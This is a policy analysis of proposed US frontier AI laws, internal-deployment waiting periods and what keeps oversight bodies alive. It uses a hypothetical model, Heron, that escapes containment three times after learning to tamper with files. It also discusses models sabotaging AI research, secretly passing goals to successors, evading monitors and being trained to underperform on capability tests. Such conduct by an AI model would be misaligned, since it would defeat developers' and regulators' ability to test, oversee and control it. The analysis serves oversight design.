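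### When the rules would start

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, they would start on 1 September 2028. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, training a model of a given ability would by then take about a fifteenth of the computation needed at signing (6^1.5 ≈ 15).

Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government has to hire evaluators, write standards and take public comments. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is faster. It gives officials 180 days to write the main rules, and developers a year to publish frameworks and hire their first auditors. If it were signed on the same date, the rules would be due by 28 August 2027 and the first audits by 1 March 2028.

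Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency orders halting a model. But for most of the first 18 months, the Secretary would have no evaluators inside the companies and would depend on voluntary testing, incident reports and the press to learn of an emergency. A better schedule would put evaluators in the companies first. They could begin with the tests the centre already runs and apply the new standards once these were ready.

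Even these dates depend on Congress acting soon. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the July bill still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Heron under each bill

This scenario assumes that each bill had been law for several years by July 2027, that training Heron had taken more than 10^26 operations, and that Larkfield was big enough to face the strictest duties. Heron then fails its July test as before, with three contained escapes.

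Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield's framework would matter most. The July text requires a developer to follow its own framework, and Larkfield's does not allow any run to escape, so using Heron anyway would break the law. Larkfield could instead amend the framework to allow escapes that a second barrier catches, and publish its reasons within 30 days. A licensed organisation might object and recommend a repair. The government could suspend Heron, but an escape that the second barrier caught would be weak evidence of an emergency.

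The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release, so Larkfield could apparently start using Heron internally in July. In October, the regulator could refuse to approve the release until Larkfield had repaired the coding tasks that taught Heron to tamper with files. By then, Heron might have spent three months helping to build its successor.

Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator would be at Larkfield and would see the three escapes as they happened. Heron would have to meet the government's standard before internal use. If the standard required 95% confidence in an escape rate below 1%, Heron would fail by a wide margin, and Larkfield would have to go back to the 14 June checkpoint. If the standard were vague, the evaluator would have to argue with Larkfield's managers about the second barrier. The evaluator would have more authority than a private auditor but would rely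 on similar arguments.

The differences would shrink if one run had got past both barriers and damaged another company's servers. The July FRONTIER text would require a report of the loss of control, and officials under any of the bills would have good reason to keep Heron off the market. Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly make Larkfield pay for the damage.

### Objections and replies

**Open-weight models.** A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so a regulator who doubts a model may never let the developer publish them. Researchers and small companies would then lose models that they can study and adapt, and could turn to Chinese ones that no American regulator has approved. The July FRONTIER text partly addresses this by treating the publication of weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment, rather than forbidding it. Its spending threshold also exempts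 a university that adapts someone else's model. Neither it nor any other domestic law can effectively control dangerous weights published abroad.

**Cost** is a weak objection for the largest developers. If assessments cost $20 million a year, three years of them would cost $60 million, or 0.6% of the $10 billion that a company must spend on AI development to count as very large under the July text. The burden would be heavier for a company that had just crossed a lower threshold, which is a reason to keep the demanding duties for the top tier.

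Leading developers are seldom more than a few months apart, so a company can lose its lead while waiting two months for approval. A deadline for the regulator would help, but the law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would give developers a reason to submit more material than officials can read in time. If a missed deadline led to an automatic ban, developers could be blocked because the government had too few staff. The law could instead allow the regulator one extension, provided it publishes its reasons, and let a court order a decision after that.

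Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer, and the MONITOR Act is the most exposed to it, because a president who controls the regulator could favour one company's model over another's. Anthropic's draft deals with this by requiring the government to go to court before it can issue an order, but that leaves the public at risk while the judge decides. Letting the government issue the order first and defend it in court afterwards would shift the burden to the developer.

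Whether the government should halt a developer before or after a review depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a wrongly halted developer loses $200 million during a six-week review. Halting first is worth it if the expected damage in those six weeks exceeds that loss. For an accident causing $1 billion in damage, the smallest sum in Anthropic's draft, the chance of it happening in that time would have to be above 20%. For one causing $50 billion, the chance would only have to be above 0.4%. The government should therefore be able to halt a developer first for the dangers these bills mainly address, provided that the order expires after a few weeks unless a court upholds it.

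Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the committee considering the FRONTIER Act, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Such a narrow power leaves less room for abuse and may be easier to pass than a licensing system, but officials could use it only after something had gone visibly wrong.

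## Tests before a model may be used inside the company

Most of the regimes described so far test a model before its public release, but by then the developer's own staff may have used it for weeks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Protections may also be weaker during internal use. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes AI research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

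The worry predates these cases. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that AI companies would be the first users of the world's most advanced systems. In the second half of 2026, several writers proposed specific rules to address this, which differ mainly in how long a company must wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

### A fingerprint and a waiting period

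*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the most detailed of these rules. The developer would have to file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor and wait at least X calendar days before anyone at the company could use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing. A legislature would set X at 10 to start and perhaps raise it to 90, because some faults take longer to find in more capable models. These include faults that appear only when many agents work together, or when one agent works for a long time and keeps a memory.

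A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If Larkfield changed one of Heron's 200 billion weights, the string would be completely different. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, so Larkfield can file it without revealing them.

The filing proves that Larkfield had those exact weights on that day. If the auditor later hashes a model running on Larkfield's servers and gets the same string, that model is the one Larkfield filed. The filing doesn't prove that anyone tested the model, or that Larkfield has no unfiled ones. Honest use could also cause mismatches. Companies often compress a model's weights to run it more cheaply, and a compressed copy has a different hash, so Larkfield would have to file that copy as well.

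The rule covers a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in the family is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Suppose "substantially" means at least five points on some capability index, and the last model to complete its wait scored 150. A model that scores 154 is exempt. If Larkfield's next model scores 158, the rule covers it even though it is only four points better than the previous one, because the comparison is still with 150. A developer that wrongly treated a model as exempt would face a penalty, and the rule would not apply to models below a minimum level of capability.

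In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. For example, if a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained a repaired version that could counter it, the developer could use that version at once. A public body would then have to confirm or revoke the auditor's decision.

Larkfield could keep training Heron during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too, but a developer that had to stop training each time it submitted a checkpoint would submit fewer checkpoints. Algorithms would also keep improving during the pause, so capabilities could jump when training resumed.

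This leaves a gap, because a model in reinforcement learning is already acting on tasks. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes how an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration in September to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. A wait before internal use would not prevent an escape during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, puts the check earlier by calling for developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is still working out what the documentation should contain, but the two rules would complement each other well.

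The core of the November rule also sets a period of time but no pass mark. A legislature that adopted it would need to add a pass mark. Otherwise, the company could start using Heron in April even if the model had failed every test in March.

### How old is the newest usable model?

If X is 30 and Larkfield files a checkpoint's hash on 3 March, it may use that checkpoint from 2 April. If it saves a new checkpoint and files its hash every week, the next one, from 10 March, becomes usable on 9 April. On 8 April the staff are still using a checkpoint that is 36 days old, so the newest usable model is always between 30 and 36 days old.

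| X | Checkpoint of 3 March is free on | Age of the newest usable checkpoint | Checkpoints waiting at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 13 March | 10 to 16 days | 1 or 2 |
| 30 days | 2 April | 30 to 36 days | 4 or 5 |
| 90 days | 1 June | 90 to 96 days | 12 or 13 |

Ten days looks too short. It includes at most eight working days, while under the European code at least 20 are appropriate for most evaluations. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before release and actively evaluated it for three. An X of 30 would allow about that much time. But nobody could test every weekly checkpoint that thoroughly, so Larkfield would probably run quick automated tests on all of them and save the long tests for the few it most wanted to use.

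How much the restriction slows Larkfield's research depends on how much better the newest model is than the one Larkfield may use. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers about 1.6 times as fast but speeds up AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because progress also depends on experiments, computing power and data. If the newest checkpoint would speed Larkfield up 1.2 times and the older one 1.15 times, Larkfield gets about 4% less done with the older one and loses little more than a day a month. If the newest checkpoint later gives a tenfold speedup and the older one a fivefold speedup, Larkfield would work at half the pace it otherwise could during the same 30 days.

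### Would a short wait slow anything down?

Amodei wants any law on frontier AI to include limits on the speed of self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. The proposed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help with AI research. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait, although its written policy from July set no minimum.

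Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model of how AI research might accelerate to estimate how much a waiting period before internal use would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written that pacing might give "an extra year or two". If the delay grew in proportion to the 60-day result, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, since the delay per day of waiting fell from 2.6 days in the 14-day case to 2.1 in the 60-day case.

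These numbers come from a single forecasting model and could be far off. But they suggest that a wait long enough for testing is much too short to slow AI development, so a legislature should decide which of these goals it wants the wait to serve before it chooses X.

### Nine months, or a public release first

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes, among its options for slowing AI development, a rule that only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier may do AI research or assist with it. This would delay the point at which a model doing that research is capable enough to sabotage it or secretly give its successor its own goals. The public would also usually get a model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society some time to react. The rule would have the most effect if AI research accelerated sharply. People who doubt that it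 will should find the rule easy to accept, because they would expect it to change very little.

The same feature makes it slow to take effect. The group's other main option is to cap the computing power companies spend on making models more capable, for example by requiring them to use 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge such caps about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag does more later.

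Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would add to Amodei's wait the condition that the public must have had a model for at least 90 days before that model may build its successor. Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public has even less reason to trust it to train the next one. He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule, because releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help the company's research. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes that companies use only released models for internal research. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. That is more than four months of progress at the pace before Mythos, when Anthropic's models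 had been gaining 13.6 points a year.

Lorica is unconvinced, because public use may not reveal what a model does once it has a developer's research tools. Another problem with Patel's comparison is that some models are dangerous mainly because of what users would do with them. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen might be fairly safe with 200 vetted researchers but very unsafe with millions of strangers. Patel would let a company hold a model back while it builds filters, but if the filters never became good enough, the company could never use the model for research. Patel would accept that outcome, because monitors that miss a bioweapon request would probably miss sabotage too. That is a good reason to doubt the monitors, but it doesn't show that releasing the model is the best way to test them.

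*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's release without also delaying its development and internal use. This happens when a testing regime's only checkpoint is at release.

The table shows how the proposals would apply to Heron if it finished training on 12 July 2027, passed its tests and went on sale on 1 October.

| Proposal | What has to wait | Heron may start on |
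|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment, 14 days | AI research | 26 July |
| annawang's rule, with X = 30 | All internal use except safety testing | 11 August |
| Amodei's proposed law, 60 to 90 days | AI research | 10 September to 10 October |
| Patel, 90 days after release | Building a successor | 30 December |
| AI Futures Project, nine months | AI research | 12 April 2028 |

### Disclosure and measurement

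A weaker option is to let companies use new models immediately but require them to report that use. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that criticised SB 53 as too weak. The framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

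Anthropic already publishes three measurements of this kind: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let outside evaluators check them. If every developer had to report the same figures, officials could see how quickly the companies were automating research before deciding how long a lag should be. But reporting alone would not delay a model's use inside the company. If Larkfield disclosed in September that Heron had written most of its successor's training code since July, the disclosure would come too late to prevent any damage from that work.

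The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, wants companies to disclose any system at or above their own state of the art, whatever its stage of development. It would use the classified benchmark from the June executive order to decide which systems qualify. The government would then learn about unreleased models much earlier than it does under the order. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was outstanding at AI research could go unreported.

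Lags and disclosure rules both depend on a good measure of capability. The pre-training loss that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that developers can change the figure by altering the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which may be more dangerous.

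Kaplan's figures show how a limit on loss could fail. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher (worse) loss of about 0.902 but scored 149. A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Companies also calculate loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss falls but not the loss values themselves.

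Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The research speedup is closest to what a research lag is supposed to control. The measure of evasion would help to set X, because a model that is good at evading monitors needs longer and better-disguised tests. The companies themselves would supply all three measures, so these need outside checks at least as much as loss does.

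### What counts as a covered model, or as AI research?

Lorica asks what a ban on self-improvement would prohibit. Possible cases include an engineer using a coding agent to tidy up a training program, and an agent running a hundred experiments and picking the best result. A nine-month lag applies only to AI research, so it depends on auditors being able to decide which uses count.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest that a good definition should cover enough work that restricting it really slows progress, hold up when companies relabel what they do, and be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on. The simplest definition that meets all three criteria would count everything an AI company does. They propose leaving out many types of work so that companies can still use computing power to improve safety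 and serve outside users. In doubtful cases, they would rather include harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI, and they would ignore activities that take little computing power.

The November hash rule mostly avoids this problem by blocking all internal use except testing. Larkfield's accountants would have to wait for Heron too, but that is a small drawback given that auditors can apply the rule without reading everyone's work.

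The rule still has to identify models that are "substantially more capable", which is becoming harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The best response is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the rule covers every new model from a frontier developer unless the developer can show that it is no more capable than the last one. Uncertainty would then lead to more waiting.

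### Gaming the choice of checkpoint

A developer might file an early checkpoint, wait 30 days and then use a later, stronger version that it described as essentially the same. Some versions of the proposal would let it make that argument, because they count the 30 days from the filing of any "sufficiently similar" checkpoint. Requiring an exact hash match prevents this, because Heron's 12 July weights don't match the hash of its 14 June weights.

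Filing a hash takes almost no effort, though, so Larkfield could file dozens and pick whichever did best in the tests. If 12 flawed checkpoints each have a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. For the same reason, if one checkpoint fails, the auditor can treat its neighbours as failures until Larkfield explains the difference. The auditor should also choose some of the checkpoints for full testing, and a hash should start the clock only once the tests have begun.

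A company could also train a model to do badly on tests of research ability so that it appeared to fall below the threshold. The AI Futures Project thinks this is detectable. Testers could train the model a little further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and AI auditors could search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

### Checking a secretive company

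None of this works if the company can run an unfiled model without anyone noticing. Suppose Larkfield runs 200 groups of servers, one of which holds a checkpoint not yet cleared for internal use, and an auditor checks the model hashes on ten random groups each week. The auditor has a 5% chance of finding the checkpoint each week, and about a 19% chance over four weeks. The auditor would do much better with software that records the hash every time a server loads a model, plus surprise visits to check that nobody has bypassed it.

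That requires someone inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers need the same access as employees. It also argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Anthropic has begun to give METR's researchers this kind of access. Interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties would also help, since hiding a large model takes the cooperation of many people.

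Companies in other countries would be harder to check. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) explains that the technical tools for confirming what a data centre is computing are not ready. A treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The lack of tools is a serious problem for an international lag but not for a domestic one, because a government can send inspectors into companies on its own territory.

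### Rivals abroad

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. A nine-month lag is longer than that. Gould and Bostock calculate that even a 60-day wait would delay the most advanced systems by 126 days. A delay that long would use up a four-month lead.

This assumes that Chinese progress would continue unchanged, which the AI Futures Project doubts. Chinese companies learn a lot from the outputs of American models and from American algorithms, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped completely, and the United States could speed up again if it started to lose its lead. Speed also helps a company less if it can't protect its weights, because a spy could steal a superhuman model soon after the company built it. Slowing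 down while improving security might even lengthen the American lead.

The year is a guess, and a government might not notice in time that it had lost its lead. A 30-day wait carries much less of this risk than a nine-month lag. The longer lag would make sense only with regular measurements of Chinese models and a clear rule for when to relax it.

### Safety research would have to wait too

Many safety researchers now work with AI assistants, and delaying internal use of new models would keep them from using the best ones. If Heron could find flaws in Larkfield's monitoring twice as fast as the previous model, delaying its use would leave those flaws in place for longer.

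Every version of the rule discussed here that leaves time for testing lets researchers study the new model itself, which is the most urgent safety work. Letting them use the model as an assistant is harder to allow, because many projects improve both safety and capability, and a company would have a strong incentive to call its work safety research. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them.

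A better exception would require the company to publish the work it does under the exception. Under the AI Futures Project's plan for reserving computing power for safety research, auditors would let the company redact sensitive code but make sure that any advance in capability became public. A company that used the exception to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors got for free. The group would start with about 5% of a company's computing power, which would limit the harm even if the company spent all of it on capability, and would raise the share once the arrangement was working.

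## Why some testing commitments last and others lapse

Anthropic's managers can shorten the company's 14-day wait whenever they choose, and a later Congress could repeal a law requiring a 60-day wait. Either rule would have to survive years when few people think much about AI accidents. Political scientists have studied what happened to rules on poverty, pollution and transport after the alarm that prompted them faded, but only some of their findings apply well to AI testing.

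### How a policy window opens and closes

A policy window is a short period in which public attention, a worked-out proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied American federal policy on health and transport, developed the idea and called these three ingredients "streams". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that attention can jump to a new problem overnight, but a proposal needs a long period of "softening", in which officials, researchers and interest groups rework it until it looks feasible, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Anyone who starts drafting when the crisis arrives is probably too late, and most windows close unused.

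California's frontier AI law fits this account closely. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill's sponsor introduced a new one without a shutdown requirement, and legislators then cut the new bill's maximum fine by 90 percent.

Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* lists Kingdon's reasons why policy windows close: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. A voluntary agreement can therefore do damage if it makes a problem look solved.

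Public support alone doesn't open a policy window, a period when major change is possible. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of American gun control. In 2019, 63% of adults wanted stricter laws on gun sales, and more than 90% supported universal background checks. Support for new laws jumped after each mass shooting, but public interest generally faded within a month, faster than Congress could pass a bill. In 2022, Congress passed its first major gun safety law in decades, but the law didn't include universal background checks.

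### What happens when attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" that most American domestic problems go through. At first only experts worry. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which becomes confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the way things are. They become discouraged or bored and turn their attention to another issue.

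Downs wrote that institutions founded during the alarm "almost always persist" and keep having some effect after it passes. If he is right, supporters of AI testing should concentrate on getting a testing body founded, even a weak one, while people are frightened.

The evidence is less encouraging. Congress replaced Downs's own example, the War on Poverty's Office of Economic Opportunity, in 1975. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) examined 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The government had terminated 250 of them (59%) by the end of 1997, and the median agency had lasted ten years. The evidence better supports Downs on timing, as *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that organisational activity in government peaks when public concern is highest or just afterwards.

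Downs thought an issue was likely to fade if most people don't suffer from it, if the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if it isn't exciting. AI accidents meet the first two conditions but so far not the third, because models that break into other companies' systems make news, and new cases kept appearing through the autumn of 2026. Attention could therefore last longer than usual, at least until such break-ins seem routine.

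Polls can mislead here because their results depend on the question asked. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* describes a Harris poll that asked Americans for the "two or three biggest problems" they wanted the next president or Congress to act on. Mentions of pollution fell sharply after 1970. The article attributes this to the rise of other issues and less news coverage, but its title still calls the environment an enduring concern. Similarly, the share of people who say they worry about AI could stay high for years after they stop naming it among the biggest problems, and legislators probably respond more to the problems people name.

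### The fight after a law passes

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts a policy as adopted once a government has formally chosen it over the alternatives. In Brown University's *Healthy change* (2016), political scientist Eric Patashnik explains that his book *Reforms at Risk* examines why, after adoption, some reforms become entrenched while later policymakers abandon others. The book's main lesson, he told the Niskanen Center, is that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted".

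Kelman (2008) writes in *How to sustain reforms* that reforms made for the general public, without powerful interest groups behind them, last best if they change institutions or the way policy is made. Drawing on her experience of running a reform programme in the Clinton administration, Kamarck adds in *Reinventing Reform* that leaders are often out of power by the time a reform produces results.

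Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, avoided much of this. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Johnson was confident older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits.

AI testing has no group of people who know they benefit from it and would defend it. Its main benefit is preventing accidents, and nobody can know that they were personally spared one. The costs fall on a few companies, which know what they are paying. On Patashnik's account, a testing law will not last unless it creates people with a stake in keeping it, such as evaluators, insurers, or developers who have already paid to comply.

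### Agencies designed by people who expect to lose

Another political scientist, Terry Moe, explains in his 1989 essay *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (summarized in Wikisum's notes, *Moe*) why an agency may be weak from the start. The groups that win a new agency know that they may lose the next election, so they protect it with detailed rules, professional staff and few political appointees. Their opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and ask for appeals, delays and compulsory justifications that make the agency less effective. Presidents then add their own controls. Moe also argues that choices made when an agency is founded normally last longer than later ones.

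This predicts much of what is in the AI proposals, including the court hearing in Anthropic's October draft and the cost-benefit test in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Whatever the drafters intended, both provisions give opponents of regulation very effective ways to slow a regulator down.

In *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), Moe adds that people can walk away from a bad contract, but the losers in a democratic vote can't escape the result without leaving the country. AI developers can walk away more easily, because they can withhold a model from a small country such as Britain.

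De Figueiredo's reply to Moe, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, treats politics as a game that the same players repeat indefinitely. Under some conditions, rivals who expect to take turns in power will leave each other's policies alone, because each wants the same treatment later. An AI testing law with sponsors from both parties might survive this way without elaborate protection, but only if the law contained something each party wanted to keep.

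### The window of 2026

Alarm about AI rose several times in 2026. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April led to the June executive order, and the break-ins by internal models followed in July. In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic.

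Within about a week, members of both parties were promoting bills together. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their plan for federal testing and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, promoted a "kill switch" bill. Representatives Russell Fry and Suhas Subramanyam, one from each party, were founding a group to work on a federal framework and give small AI companies a say in it. Solender notes that crises have often produced such cooperation, which matters because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

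On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations sent the Senate their minimum terms. They wanted safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and no replacement of strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

Attention was therefore high and proposals were ready, but the president and the House speaker lacked the political will to act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. The House then left for a six-week recess that ran past the November election.

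There were also too many proposals. The three main bipartisan bills would each have given the leading role to a different department (Energy, Commerce or Homeland Security). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was writing another bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not published it. No bill had enough support to advance, which is a common reason for Kingdon's policy windows to close.

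Two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump signed the White House accord with six companies. Its design closely resembled what Johnson had described on 15 September, and it needed no vote. The companies could now say they were already hiring auditors, which gave legislators who wanted to avoid the subject a reason to wait.

It still left some chance of federal legislation. More incidents came out in October, the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and two new bills and a revised FRONTIER Act were in circulation by early December. Lieu had already proposed a bipartisan committee on AI if the Democrats took the House. But a federal law still needs either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Trump might sign one, given how quickly he went from "hoax" to a signing ceremony, though he may prefer arrangements he can change by himself.

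### What protects an agency

Lewis's study also estimated how an agency's design affects how long it lasts. The table converts the study's logarithmic estimates into multiples. An agency with none of the listed features has an even chance of surviving about 9.6 years, and each feature multiplies that figure by the amount shown.

| Feature | Effect on median life | Median life with this feature alone |
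|---|---|---|
| Created by statute, not by executive action | × 1.6 | 16 years |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | × 1.5 | 15 years |
| Leaders must come from both parties | × 3.2 | 31 years |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | × 4.1 | 39 years |
| Has regulatory functions | × 2.6 | 25 years |
| Run by a board or commission | × 0.5 | 5 years |

These figures are rough, especially the one for fixed terms. Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency does and for divided government at its founding, but could not directly measure how much support each agency had outside government. Popular agencies may simply get better protection and also last longer. Lewis's explanation is that agencies shielded from presidents stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish them.

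A **statute** helps a testing commitment last because it is hard to repeal. An opponent may need to convince only the president to end an agency created by executive action, but has to win over the relevant committees, both chambers and the president to end one created by law. Mistakes in a statute are just as hard to remove. California's threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, became outdated within a year of taking effect. A statute isn't always necessary, though. President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 through an executive reorganisation plan, and it has outlived many agencies that Congress created.

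Fees protect an agency from a legislature that would rather cut off its funding than openly abolish it. Lewis's figure for budget independence supports this indirectly, since some of the agencies that escape White House review fund themselves. Research by Stuart Kasdin, reported by the Niskanen Center, also found that programmes funded through the tax code or as entitlements survive better. But an agency funded by developers' fees has a reason to keep developers happy, especially if the fees need regular renewal, as the FDA's do. A permanent levy on all frontier developers, with the rate set in law, would reduce this problem.

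Fixed terms are meant to keep an agency's head in office past an election. One might have helped the US testing centre, which lost a director within days of his appointment in April 2026, but fixed terms protect less than they seem to. Lewis cites research showing that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board in about two years on average by filling vacancies, despite its members' fixed terms. In 2020 the Supreme Court also ruled that the president could dismiss the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. A board with members from both parties might last longer. On Lewis's estimates, a board with fixed terms and party balance lasts about 2.5 times as long as an agency with none of these three features (0.5 × 1.5 × 3.2, calculated from unrounded figures), while a board with fixed terms alone lasts slightly less long than an agency with none.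 But boards are slow, and a testing agency may have to halt a model within hours. It would make sense to let one official issue an emergency order and have the board confirm it within a few days.

Publishing results protects a regime by making its decline visible. If a testing body normally reports on every leading model, journalists and legislators will notice when a report is missing. Publication also helps with Kamarck's problem, because a new government can see the results of the tests it inherited. But developers may share less if they expect the results to embarrass them, and some findings would help attackers, so a body may have to publish its conclusions and methods but withhold the details.

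### Rules that defend themselves

**Several bodies with overlapping powers** are harder to disable than one. Suppose a state regulator, a federal agency and a foreign institute can each test Larkfield's models, and each has a 40% chance of losing that power within ten years. The chance of all three losing it would be only 6.4% (0.4³) if the losses were independent, but they aren't, because one federal law could override every state at once, and one White House request in September 2026 was enough to delay British testing. Overlap also leads to repeated tests and conflicting orders, and each body may assume another is watching. Agreements to share results would avoid some repetition.

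Certification can turn regulated companies into defenders of the rules. Once Larkfield has spent $60 million on meeting a testing standard, repeal would mainly help competitors that haven't. Such companies are the closest thing an AI testing law could have to the older voters who defend Medicare. But they will also defend the standard they have met against a better one.

Automatic tightening relies on inaction being easier than action. Lewis gives the example of presidential plans to reorganise agencies, which for most of the period from 1945 to 1983 took effect unless Congress stopped them in time. Members found it hard to organise against a plan before the deadline, which gave the president an advantage. A testing law could similarly lower its compute threshold or raise its security requirements each year unless the regulator published a reason not to. Developers would then have to argue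 publicly for a delay. But if a badly chosen schedule covered harmless models, the complaints could get the whole law repealed.

Scheduled reviews bring officials back to a subject after the public has lost interest. A review is much safer than an expiry date. Congress extended the president's reorganisation power eight times between 1953 and 1971 and renewed it again in 1977, but the power lapsed after the Supreme Court struck down the kind of congressional veto that Congress had relied on in granting it. A testing law with an expiry date would also risk lapsing at every renewal, because its opponents would only have to prevent a vote. They would have to win a vote to end rules that stay in force during and after a review.

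### Legislate now or wait?

Supporters of quick action argue that the chance to pass a law may not last. Those who want to wait reply that a hurried law could leave weak or mistaken rules in place for decades, and Moe's point about founding choices supports their argument.

Suppose a strong testing law is worth 10 points a year and a weak one 4, and the next opportunity to legislate comes in five years. A weak law passed today is worth 40 points over ten years, even if nobody ever improves it. Waiting yields nothing for the first five years, then a chance of a strong law worth 50 points over the remaining five. Waiting is therefore better only if that chance is above 80%. If legislators could also improve the weak law at the next opportunity, waiting would look even worse.

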